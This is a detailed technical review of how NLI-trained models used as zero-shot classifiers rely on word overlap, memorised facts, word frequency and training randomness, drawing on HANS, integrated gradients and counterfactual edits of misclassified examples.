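Untuned BERT has no output for entailment, so it was tested through its ability to fill in hidden words. Each prompt consisted of the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis, and the test compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. The test pairs came from HANS, where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise whether or not the premise entails it. A model that relies on this overlap to predict entailment gets the entailed half right and the other half wrong.

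They then trained the same model on small samples of 16 to 512 NLI pairs and repeated the test. In a second version, they balanced the samples by drawing equally from four levels of overlap for each class, so that overlap no longer helped predict the answer.

| Training examples | Ordinary sample: entailed half | Ordinary sample: other half | Balanced sample: entailed half | Balanced sample: other half |
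|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 53.1% | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 9.3% |
| 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 82.2% | 21.5% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 69.8% | 35.1% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 7.7% |
| 256 | 98.1% | 3.3% | 84.9% | 17.5% |
| 512 | 100% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT did about equally well on both halves of HANS. After fine-tuning on 32 ordinary examples, it labeled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. It wasn't simply giving that label to every input, because its accuracy on MNLI's development pairs rose from 42.0% before fine-tuning to 61.4% with 512 examples. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

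Pretraining probably contributes to the models' bias towards answering "entailment" when two sentences share words. Untuned BERT got only 55.3% on HANS overall, and a model that close to guessing can't show much of a bias. Thirty-two examples are also very few for learning a new rule from scratch. It seems more likely that pretraining had already made shared words easy for BERT to detect and the examples only tied them to the answer "yes". The balanced samples support this reading, because the models still leaned heavily towards entailment even though overlap didn't predict the class. The balanced results vary between runs by more than 15 points either way in some rows, so changes from row to row mean little, but scores on the entailed half are far higher in every row.

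The result also doesn't apply to Ma and colleagues' classifier, which used BERT's next-sentence output instead of its word predictions. The next-sentence output could favour shared words even if the word predictions don't.

The amount of overlap matters a great deal for label hypotheses. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on all of MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged. The last column below shows the rate of false entailments, which is 100% minus their accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

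| Overlap | Entailed pairs recognised | Other pairs wrongly called entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 17.0% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 13.8% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 4.9% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 3.3% |
| None | 61.6% | 4.8% |

The model is strongly biased towards entailment only at full overlap. At low overlap it has the opposite bias, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias, and it misses many true entailments. A hypothesis like "This text is about politics" has an overlap of 0.2 if it shares only the word "politics" with the text, so it falls in the range where false entailments are rare. Without the template, the bare label "politics" would have full overlap with any text that contains the word.

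But these figures don't rule out an effect from the keyword rule. The overlap measure gives "the" and "is" the same weight as "politics", and a match on the one word that distinguishes the labels may have a much larger effect than a match on a random word in a photo caption.

### Judging entailment from memory

Large generative models can classify entailment from a written instruction and a few examples, but the many facts they learned in pretraining create a new source of error. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attestation bias, in which a model predicts entailment because its training text supports the hypothesis, regardless of the premise.

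In one of their examples, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They changed the premise to "George Bush resided in Texas", so the hypothesis is still true but no longer follows from the premise. They did the same throughout a set of short sentence pairs, replacing the premise's predicate (the part that relates the two names) with a random one that fits the same kinds of names. Nearly every "entailed" answer on the new pairs is therefore a false positive, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the swaps had accidentally produced real entailments.

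McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, giving each four worked examples. They also prompted each model to label the hypothesis alone as true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled the hypothesis true, it was 1.9 (LLaMA), 2.2 (GPT-3.5) or 2.0 (PaLM) times as likely to predict wrongly that a random premise entailed it. GPT-3.5 made this error for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labelled true and 18.8% of the others. Instructing it to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed these rates, which fell to 39.0% and 17.6%.

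This comparison can't fully establish the cause, because hypotheses that a model labels true may differ from the rest in other ways. So the researchers also changed the names and kept the logic the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference holds for any other exporter and product. Yet GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% with the original names to 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, while its precision didn't fall. Many of its correct answers must have depended on recognising the names. LLaMA and PaLM, which had no training after pretraining, showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that the bias starts in pretraining.

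This rule should matter little for ordinary topic labels. "This text is about politics" is a claim about the input text, so general knowledge cannot determine whether it is true. The risk is greater when the label is itself a claim about the world. A classifier that looks for articles supporting the claim "Smoking causes cancer" could accept an article that only mentions smoking, because the model has seen the claim so often.

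### Common words as a sign of entailment

McKenna and colleagues found another rule, the relative frequency bias. A model with this bias tends to answer "entailed" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. The reverse inference fails, and its hypothesis uses the less common expression. The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement entails a more general one.

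To measure the effect of predicate frequency, they estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books and left out the third of the pairs in which the two predicates were about equally common. They again used random premises, so that the right answer was never "entailed", and replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" to stop the models from relying on remembered facts. The three models gave a false "entailed" 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common predicate as when it had the less common one. The effect was weaker with the real names left in, perhaps because the models could then rely on remembered facts.

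If the bias toward common words extends to nouns, a common label in a topic classifier, such as "food", would have an advantage over a rarer one, such as "infrastructure", on any text. Along with keyword matching and class size, that could help explain the pattern that Yin and colleagues noticed in the situation data. However, McKenna and colleagues measured the bias only for predicates, and a fixed template has the same predicate for every label.

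### Replacing the names

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the attestation bias to improve entailment judgments. Its method has a language model rewrite the premise into several alternatives that are true according to what the model learned in training, asks about entailment for each, and combines the answers.

Suppose a model has to decide whether "Harlow Ltd bought Penn Foods" entails "Harlow Ltd owns Penn Foods", and it has never heard of either company. It could substitute several pairs of companies it knows, such as Google and YouTube, and judge whether "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". A model that only checks whether each conclusion is true then tends to get the right answer, because a real entailment gives a true conclusion whenever the premise is true, while a bad inference should give some false ones.

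The method improved the results of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B and reduced the attestation bias, although a gap remained. However, most well-known takeovers involve a larger company buying a smaller one, so "is larger than" could pass this test even though buying a company doesn't entail being larger. The method is also of limited use for topic labels because their hypotheses have no names to replace.

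### Newer language models

The models that McKenna and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Later work finds related biases in newer models, though not always with the same test. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (2025) reports that language models still rely too much on remembered statements in NLI. Cheng, Li and colleagues try to reduce this by training on counterfactual examples and, like McKenna and colleagues, test with random predicates in the premises.

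Other studies use formal logic, where a valid argument can have a false conclusion. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six datasets. They told the models to use only the premises, but average accuracy was 72% when the logic agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. Asking a model first whether the conclusion was believable cut the gap from 14 points to 7. Their comparison of models covers only valid arguments, so the errors are rejections of conclusions that follow. It shows that knowledge interferes with inference, but doesn't measure how many false entailments result.

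*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds directions in the internal activity of Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models that correspond to "valid" and "plausible". Models in which these directions were more alike showed a stronger bias. Pushing a model's activity along the plausibility direction also changed its answers about validity. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between two sets of answers.

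The problem was still open enough in 2026 to be the subject of a shared competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers measure how much accuracy depends on validity and on plausibility, average the differences into a "content effect" (CE), and mark down each system's accuracy accordingly:

`combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))`

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the bias as a tendency to overrate arguments that fit world knowledge, which produces false positives. The team's system starts from mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder with prior NLI training, and adds artificial syllogisms to separate logic from plausibility.

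Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) followed up on the relative frequency bias more directly in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, first looking for it in the training data. In both MNLI and RTE, the hypothesis has more common verbs than the premise on average when the pair is an entailment, and less common verbs when it isn't. The differences in MNLI are small. On a scaled measure of frequency, hypothesis verbs average 72.7 and premise verbs 69.3 in entailments, compared with 65.8 and 69.1 in the other pairs.

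They then split a test set into pairs that the frequency rule gets right and pairs that it gets wrong. They tested four models before and after training on a set of counterfactual but logically valid inferences. The scores are areas under the curve, which measure how well a model separates the two classes.

| Model | Rule right, before | Rule right, after | Rule wrong, before | Rule wrong, after |
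|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse on pairs that go against the frequency rule even before the extra training, so NLI data can't be the only source of the bias. Training then raised the three smaller models' scores by 7 to 18 points on pairs where the rule gives the right answer, and changed them by less than 3 points on the rest. Some of the original gap may only reflect difficulty, since inferring a rare, specific verb from a common one could be harder for any model. But difficulty can't easily explain why nearly all of the improvement came on pairs that follow the rule.

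## Controlled tests of word overlap, word order and random seeds

A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment should wrongly predict entailment when a hypothesis repeats the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. Such pairs are rare in ordinary test sets, so researchers write them on purpose. They also scramble the words of a text to test whether the model relies on word order, and train the same model several times with different random seeds to see how much its behaviour depends on chance.

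### How HANS exposes a rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS to test for three rules, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
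| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested. Any clause in the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise, so a model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic will fail on all three kinds of pair.

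For each heuristic, McCoy and his co-authors wrote five templates that produce entailments and five that don't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. The entailed pairs look much like the others. For example, "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge". A model that follows the heuristic always answers "entailment", so it gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. A model that guesses gets about 50% of each kind right. They also chose nouns that suit every verb, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, such as one in which a book reads a student.

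They expected models to learn these heuristics because the heuristics usually give the correct label in MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions may not teach a model much, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases and keep the heuristic for the rest.

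### What BERT got wrong

Ma and colleagues used HANS to test a BERT model trained on MNLI, the kind of model they used for classification. The table shows their accuracy figures next to the original ones from McCoy and colleagues.

| Heuristic | Ma: entailed pairs | Ma: other pairs | McCoy: entailed pairs | McCoy: other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.5% | 2.7% | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99.8% | 1.6% | 99% | 4% |
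| Constituent | 97.2% | 17.2% | 98% | 16% |

Every error on a non-entailed pair is a false positive for entailment. Ma and colleagues' model made this error on 97.3% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

 

Only about 51% of the model's "entailment" answers on this part of the test were right. Accepting every pair would have given 50%, because half of the pairs are true entailments.

The two teams' results on lexical overlap may differ because they used different numbers of classes. Ma and colleagues merged neutral with contradiction before training, and when McCoy and colleagues did the same, their BERT fell from 16% to 4% on those pairs. Merging the classes avoids the scoring problem with the neutral logit but doesn't protect against the lexical overlap heuristic.

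The pairs are a fair test. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project got 97% right. Crowd workers got only 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences didn't push them towards answering "entailment".

BERT also departed from the heuristics on some pairs. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but on none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. McCoy and his co-authors think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier work found that it handles subject-verb agreement well. They think MNLI did too little to teach it to use that knowledge, which fits the finding that the overlap bias appears during fine-tuning.

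HANS alone can't show that overlap triggers the errors, because overlap is complete in every pair. A model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and actors would get the same scores. The SNLI comparison by Rajaee and colleagues varies the overlap. Their RoBERTa model wrongly labeled 82.4% of non-entailed pairs as entailment at full overlap, but only 7.3% when overlap was at least 0.8 and below 1. Some of that drop occurs because, in a pair that differs by one word, such as "two men" and "two women" in wheelchairs, the new word is often what makes the hypothesis false, which gives the model a cue that full-overlap pairs lack.

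### A test set from 2025

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but smaller test in *Don't Learn, Ground*. They had been using the "hard" SNLI pairs, which a simple model can't classify from the hypothesis alone. Ranking hypotheses by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, gave the right class for 44.6% of the hard pairs and 39.1% of the easy ones. This suggests that removing one shortcut from a test set can make another more useful.

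The test has 100 premises with two hypotheses each. For example, "The girl who greets the dog laughs" entails "The girl laughs" but not "The dog laughs". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so a model with the lexical overlap heuristic accepts both and scores 50%. Only the wrong hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words, so a model that accepted only such runs would score 0%.

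Ignatev and colleagues tested only one fine-tuned NLI model on these pairs, a version of RoBERTa. It scored 65.5%, better than either heuristic would, but got 69 of the 200 pairs wrong. They don't report the score by class, so the number of false positives is unknown. There could be at most 69, out of 100 non-entailment pairs, if the model recognised every true entailment, as BERT nearly did on HANS.

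The score may overstate the model's ability. Each premise has one person and one animal because the study also tested image generators, which tended to give two people the same facial expression. A model could therefore reject "The dog laughs" because dogs don't laugh, which is the kind of clue that HANS excludes. HANS has nearly the same construction, with "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" as the premise and "The senator saw the actor" as the hypothesis, and BERT was right on 1% of those pairs. RoBERTa is a stronger model, so the implausibility of a laughing dog can't explain all of the difference between its score and BERT's 1%.

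### From copied sentences to label words

A label hypothesis seldom shares more than a word or two with the text. HANS therefore doesn't test the conditions in which a classifier is normally used, and a model could fail it completely without having a keyword rule for labels.

A text can overlap with a label in two ways. It may repeat the label word, as when a report mentions a shelter and the label is "shelter", or it may contain a closely associated word, such as "thrilled" for the label "joy". The overlap formula does not count associated words as matches.

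The low-overlap end of the SNLI comparison by Rajaee and colleagues comes closest to testing the first case. BERT and RoBERTa both wrongly accepted about as many hypotheses with a little word overlap as with none.

| Overlap | RoBERTa: false entailments |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 4.0% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 6.2% |

So one shared word doesn't generally lead to a false entailment, but these averages could hide a strong effect from the few words that matter. None of the overlap tests compared hypotheses against each other, as a classifier does when it must choose one label. Those hypotheses differ only in the label, so a repeated label word could decide the result even if it raised the score very little.

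Gera, Halfon and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence about words closely associated with a label in *Zero-Shot Text Classification with Self-Training*. They ran three MNLI models on unlabelled texts, picked the most confident predictions and trained each model further on them as if they were correct. In each of these texts, they used word vectors to find the word closest in meaning to the assigned label and masked it. For example, in a sentence labelled "joy" about being thrilled that a paper was accepted, they masked "thrilled" so that the model had to learn from the rest of the sentence.

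Adding masking to the same training raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 69.8% to 71.7% for BART, from 71.7% to 72.8% for DeBERTa and from 68.6% to 70.9% for RoBERTa. The largest gain was on the emotion dataset ISEAR, where BART rose from 48.0% to 65.3%. On 20 Newsgroups, a topic dataset, BART and DeBERTa scored two to three points lower with masking.

A likely reason for the gains is that the texts a model labels most confidently often contain a giveaway word, and training on them unmasked makes the model rely on it. This explanation covers only the effect of the extra training, and the original model may have relied on the word less. Masking could also help just by making the training texts harder, whichever word is masked. Masking random words would distinguish these explanations. The scores are accuracies, so they don't show whether a giveaway word causes false positives or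 mostly helps the model find the right label.

### Scrambling the words

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of word order on classification itself by randomly shuffling the tokens of each input and rerunning the classifiers. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in points, followed by the share of predictions that stayed the same, both averaged over five shuffles.

| Model | Yahoo topics | AG News | Film reviews |
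|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | +1.6 / 54.8% | +2.7 / 84.9% | −6.4 / 84.4% |
| BERT trained on RTE | −2.0 / 77.5% | +0.3 / 90.0% | +0.6 / 94.5% |
| BERT trained on FEVER | −7.2 / 64.6% | +0.5 / 90.6% | −9.5 / 82.3% |
| Untuned BERT, NSP reversed | −5.1 / 67.2% | +0.4 / 82.7% | −13.5 / 75.9% |

They concluded that shuffling the input has little effect on performance, and raised the concern that the models may be using only shallow word patterns. The AG News figures do look striking, since the MNLI model was slightly more accurate on shuffled input.

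But topics are often recognisable without word order. A reader can tell that "cup striker the final twice in scored the" is about sports. ESA, which doesn't use word order, came within five points of the best MNLI run on AG News. The shuffling result on AG News therefore can't distinguish a model that interprets every sentence correctly from one that only matches keywords, because both could keep their topic labels after shuffling.

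The inference has a different problem on Yahoo. The MNLI model's accuracy hardly changed there, but 45.2% of its predictions did. Up to 21.8% of the texts could have gone from a correct label to a wrong one, provided slightly more went the other way. The stable accuracy hides how much the model's individual answers depend on word order, though this dependence doesn't make them more accurate.

Word order should matter more for film reviews, where a "but" or a "not" can reverse the verdict, and shuffling the words did lower most models' accuracy. The MNLI model originally scored 16.6 points above the baseline of always choosing the more common class, and shuffling reduced that lead by 6.4 points. The FEVER model and untuned BERT lost nearly half of their lead over the baseline. The RTE model did not lose accuracy, but it had scored only 52.5% before shuffling, and a model that labels nearly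 every review positive will keep its predictions whatever the word order.

According to *LIME* (2022), a paper on classification with little supervision, entailment-based classifiers perform so differently across domains because they rely heavily on lexical patterns. It cites Ma and colleagues for the problem, but their shuffling test supports the weaker claim that word order contributes little to accuracy on two topic datasets.

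A better test would apply the approach of HANS to label hypotheses, using texts where word order determines the label. For example, the invented sentences "The villagers have shelter and need water" and "The villagers have water and need shelter" contain exactly the same words, but "The people there need shelter" follows only from the second. A classifier that ignores order must give both sentences the same labels. If it assigns "water" and "shelter" to each, it produces one false positive per sentence that the topic can't explain.

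### Equal NLI scores, unequal classifiers

Ma and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI five times and kept the NLI accuracy of the five models nearly equal. The runs differed in learning rate, number of passes through the data, and random seed, which affects the order of the training examples, among other things. They did the same with RTE. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each set of five, as weighted F1 for emotions and situations and as accuracy for the rest.

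| Test | Trained on MNLI | Trained on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| NLI development set | 90.0–90.8% | 66.1–70.8% |
| Yahoo topics | 26.9–50.2% | 11.2–28.6% |
| AG News | 50.0–77.7% | 9.1–46.4% |
| Film reviews | 66.1–70.9% | 63.9–72.0% |
| Snips intents | 68.4–77.6% | 64.3–71.3% |
| Emotions | 15.7–20.5% | 3.5–4.4% |
| Situations | 14.5–18.7% | 16.9–28.3% |

The MNLI models' scores differed by less than one point on the task they were trained for, but by more than 23 points on Yahoo. One RTE model scored 9.1% on AG News. Giving every article the same label would score 25%, so the model must have systematically assigned wrong labels.

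Ma and colleagues describe this as underspecification. Several rules give almost the same answers on the training and development data, so the training data and development score don't determine which rule a model learns. These rules can still give very different answers on other data, where the model's behaviour then depends on small accidents of training.

The MNLI counts from McCoy and colleagues show how little an NLI score can reveal about such a rule. The training set has 392,702 pairs, and only 261 contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that got all of them wrong and was otherwise perfect would lose

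`261 / 392,702 = 0.07%`

of its accuracy. If the development set has a similar mix, a model with the heuristic and a model without it would be indistinguishable by their scores, although one would fail half of HANS and the other would pass. Label sentences are rarer still in MNLI, so the score says even less about how a model treats them.

In repeated runs on HANS, models with nearly equal NLI scores followed the overlap heuristic to different degrees. Rajaee and colleagues trained RoBERTa with three random seeds. Its accuracy was 87.2% ± 0.2 points on MNLI and 48.2% ± 7.8 points on the non-entailed half of HANS. For BERT, the spreads were 0.3 and 4.6 points, respectively.

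It is less clear that the same thing explains the classification results. If one run favoured the word "society" in a hypothesis, it could assign that label to thousands of Yahoo questions and lose many points, even if it compared texts and hypotheses in the same way as the other runs. Finding out would require running overlap or word-order tests on each of the five models and checking whether the results correlate with classification accuracy. The learning rate and training length also varied, so the spread can't be attributed to the seed alone.

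The spread across runs weakens comparisons based on one model per training set. The RTE model that Yin and his co-authors released scored 43.8% on Yahoo and 56.7% on AG News, above all five of the new RTE runs. On film reviews it scored 52.5%, below all five. Its near-chance result on reviews is therefore a poor guide to the general effect of training on RTE. The spread also means that a keyword rule found in one downloaded model may be weaker or absent in another with the same architecture, training data and NLI score.

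Choosing the model by its classification results reduces the risk. Ma and colleagues used labelled texts from half of the Yahoo topics to decide which version of each model to keep, and tested on the other half. Accuracy over five runs then ranged from 44.2% to 51.7%. The runs were much closer together than on the full set, although the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the topics differed. This method requires labelled texts from a similar task, which zero-shot classification was supposed to make unnecessary.

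## Reading individual errors and testing the rules they suggest

Accuracy figures can show that a classifier hardly depends on word order, but not why it mislabeled a particular text. To find that out, a researcher can guess which word caused the error and test the guess with a counterfactual edit. Ma and colleagues did this with Snips, the set of voice-assistant commands. They used integrated gradients to find the words that most influenced a score, then edited the commands or the label sentences.

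### Dividing a score among the words

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method gives each word of the input a positive or negative share of the model's score. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the input can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole score.

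Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for missing information. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance:

`share of feature i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient for feature i between b and x`

Here x is the input and b is the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, as it should. A word's share is the sum of the shares of its numbers, and all the shares together add up to a difference between two scores:

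`sum of shares = score(x) − score(b)`

The shares therefore depend on the baseline. Suppose two words raise the score from 0 to 1, but only when both are present. If the baseline has neither word, each gets a share of 0.5. If the baseline already has the first word, the second gets 1 and the first gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero, and suggest a vector of zeros for text. Ma and colleagues replaced every word with padding, a filler normally used to make inputs equally long, and kept only the markers that frame the two sentences. They don't report how the models scored this baseline.

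Sundararajan and colleagues prove that their method is the only one in its family with certain desirable properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the path and the class of methods in advance, so they can't show that the method is free of assumptions.

Different methods can highlight different words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review containing the name "eastwood". For the same BERT model, one method ranked the name as the most important word in the review, two others ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle.

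Bastings and colleagues planted rules in the training data to find out which word-highlighting methods to trust. In the simplest version, they inserted a new token into some texts and let it determine the label. BERT models trained on this data got nearly 100% on test texts with the planted rules, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered and could check whether each method ranked them at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even with simple rules, and settings such as the choice of baseline could affect the result. The researchers also doubt that highlighted words help much in finding rules about overlap or sentence structure, because those rules don't depend on any one word.

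A highlight is therefore a reason to test a word. The share of "zero" is based on comparing a command with a row of padding, whereas an edit can compare "zero" with "one" in the same command.

### The word "zero"

The table gives the case study's results. The third column is the probability of entailment for the correct label, and the last is the label the model chose.

| Model | Command | Correct label | Chosen label |
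|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | rate current essay a zero | 0.140 | Find a film screening (0.203) |
| FEVER | rate current essay a one | 0.627 | Rate a book |
| FEVER | rate current essay a five | 0.758 | Rate a book |
| RTE | for the current saga i rate 2 of 6 stars | 0.001 | Add to a playlist (0.001) |
| RTE | the same, with "novel" for "saga" | 0.925 | Rate a book |
| RTE | the same, with "essay" for "saga" | 0.029 | Search for a creative work (0.043) |
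| MNLI | make me a reservation … for a party of 4 | 0.012 | Add to a playlist (0.017) |
| MNLI | the same, with "for eating" for "for a party of 4" | 0.797 | Book a restaurant |

In the first command, "zero" contributed a large negative amount to the FEVER model's entailment score. Replacing it with "one" raised the score of the correct label from 0.140 to 0.627, and the model then chose that label. This is a good counterfactual edit because the user wants to rate the essay whether they give it a zero or a five, so the correct label doesn't change.

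Ma and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate "zero" with non-entailment, and they looked for the source in FEVER. They found the word in 407 refuted pairs and 122 supported ones, so 77% of these pairs are refuted. That would mean little if most of FEVER were refuted, but only 27% of the training claims are, leaving out those with too little information. The odds that a claim is refuted rather than supported are about nine times as high with "zero" as in the training set overall:

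`(407 / 122) / (29,775 / 80,035) = 3.34 / 0.372 = 9.0`

The comparison is rough because the training-set figures count claims, while Ma and colleagues counted pairs. They also give no count for pairs with too little information, which are non-entailments too. Including those pairs could only strengthen the association, so at most 23% of the pairs with "zero" are supported, compared with 55% of all training claims.

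The count includes pairs with "zero" in either sentence. FEVER's known artefacts are in the claims, which become hypotheses, but in the Snips command "zero" is in the premise. If most of the 407 refuted pairs have "zero" in the claim, the model would have had to learn the rule from hypotheses and apply it to a premise. Separate counts for premises and claims would show how likely this is.

A general rule that "zero" means non-entailment also doesn't fully explain the wrong label. The command is the premise for every label, so such a rule should lower all seven scores, and lowering them equally wouldn't change their order. But "rate a book" won with "one" and lost with "zero", so "zero" must have lowered the score of the correct label more than that of the film screening. A cue for non-entailment may have the most effect on pairs that the model would otherwise have accepted.

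The score also rose from 0.627 to 0.758 when "one" became "five". The model may respond to the size of the number as well, or the unusual phrase "a one" may have lowered the score slightly. Adding "zero" to a different kind of command would test whether the cue works outside ratings. It would if an invented command such as "play the album zero" got a much lower score for "I want to play music" than "play the album seven" did.

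Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may not be the models' main behaviour. They don't report how many Snips commands contain "zero", so the word's contribution to the FEVER model's errors on the dataset is unknown.

### When a strict reading causes the error

The other edits in the table are harder to interpret. Changing "saga" to "novel" raised the RTE model's score from 0.001 to 0.925, more than any other edit did. But it also changed what follows from the command. A novel is a book, whereas a saga may be a film series, and an essay is usually shorter than a book. Under the strict definition of entailment, "I want to rate a book" follows from the command with "novel" but not from the ones with "saga" or "essay". The model's scores fit that definition, so the increase is not evidence of a spurious rule.

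The MNLI model's error has a similar explanation. As described earlier, the correct label's score rose above 0.9 when "restaurant" became "place" in the label sentence. Changing the command instead, so that the reservation was "for eating" rather than "for a party of 4", raised the score to 0.797. A reservation need not be for a restaurant, and both edits address this, the first by making the label less specific and the second by making the command more specific. The second edit also removed the word "party", which might have affected the score. Keeping the party of four and adding that they want to eat would rule that out.

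A spurious cue is at fault if the score changes although the relation between the sentences stays the same, as with "zero" and "one". If the score changes because the relation does, the error comes from a strict reading, and the model's original answer was defensible. Ma and colleagues attribute such errors to the mismatch between inference and classification.

The second diagnosis is also uncertain, because "novel" occurs near "book" far more often than "saga" does, so a model that relied on word association would give similar scores. Two more edits could separate the explanations. A high score for "for the current bookshop i rate 2 of 6 stars" would suggest association, since a bookshop is closely associated with books but isn't one. "Almanac" is a rarer word for a kind of book, so a high score for it would suggest a strict reading.

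The models also differ in how readily they assign labels. The FEVER model gave "rate a book" a score of 0.758 for an essay that got a five, while the RTE model gave it 0.029 for an essay with two stars. The commands aren't identical, but the difference fits the situation data, where the FEVER model assigned far more labels than the RTE model.

All four wrong labels in the table won with low scores, between 0.001 and 0.203, because the correct label scored even lower. A cue for non-entailment can therefore cause a false positive indirectly, by pushing the correct label's score below that of a wrong label. Looking only for words that connect "rate current essay a zero" with a film screening would miss this likely cause, so an analysis of the error needs to explain the correct label's score as well as the chosen label's.

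### Texts that share a word with the wrong label

Ma and colleagues also list misclassified texts that they suspect contain misleading cue words. These are the film review about outer space, two questions from Yahoo and two commands from Snips.

| Text | Correct label | Assigned label | Models that made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about ripping music from PS2 games | Computers & Internet | Entertainment & Music | MNLI, RTE |
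| A request for a company to research family history and genealogy in Utah | Education & Reference | Family & Relationships | All three |
| book a bakery for lebanese on january 11th 2032 | Book a restaurant | Rate a book | All three |
| book a highly rated place in in in seven years at a pub | Book a restaurant | Rate a book | All three |

The classifier may have labeled the family history question by the rule "choose the family label if the text contains 'family'". The topic could also explain the label, because genealogy is about families and the template for topics is "It is related with", so the label sentence is arguably true. Many people would also be unsure whether to file the question under education or family. Replacing "family history" with "ancestry" would remove the word but keep the meaning. The word would be the better explanation if the family label's score then fell sharply,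 and the topic would be if the label stayed the same.

A better test would use the word "family" in a text unrelated to relationships. The invented questions "Which company makes the best family car?" and "Which company makes the best five-seat car?" ask for nearly the same thing, and the label "Family & Relationships" is wrong for both. A much higher score for that label on the first question would be evidence of a keyword rule that causes false positives.

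The question about PS2 games is similarly ambiguous. Copying music from a game is related to music, but the person wants technical help. Changing "music" to "soundtrack" would remove the shared word without changing the request. The FEVER model labeled the original correctly, so comparing the three models' scores before and after the edit could show whether the other two respond more strongly to the word.

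For "book a bakery", the models scored "I want to rate a book" above the correct label sentence, "I want to book a restaurant". The correct sentence also contains "book", which weakens the obvious suspicion that the models confused the verb with the noun. Each label sentence has six words and shares two with the command ("book" and "a"), so lexical overlap could have raised both scores but can't explain why the wrong one was higher.

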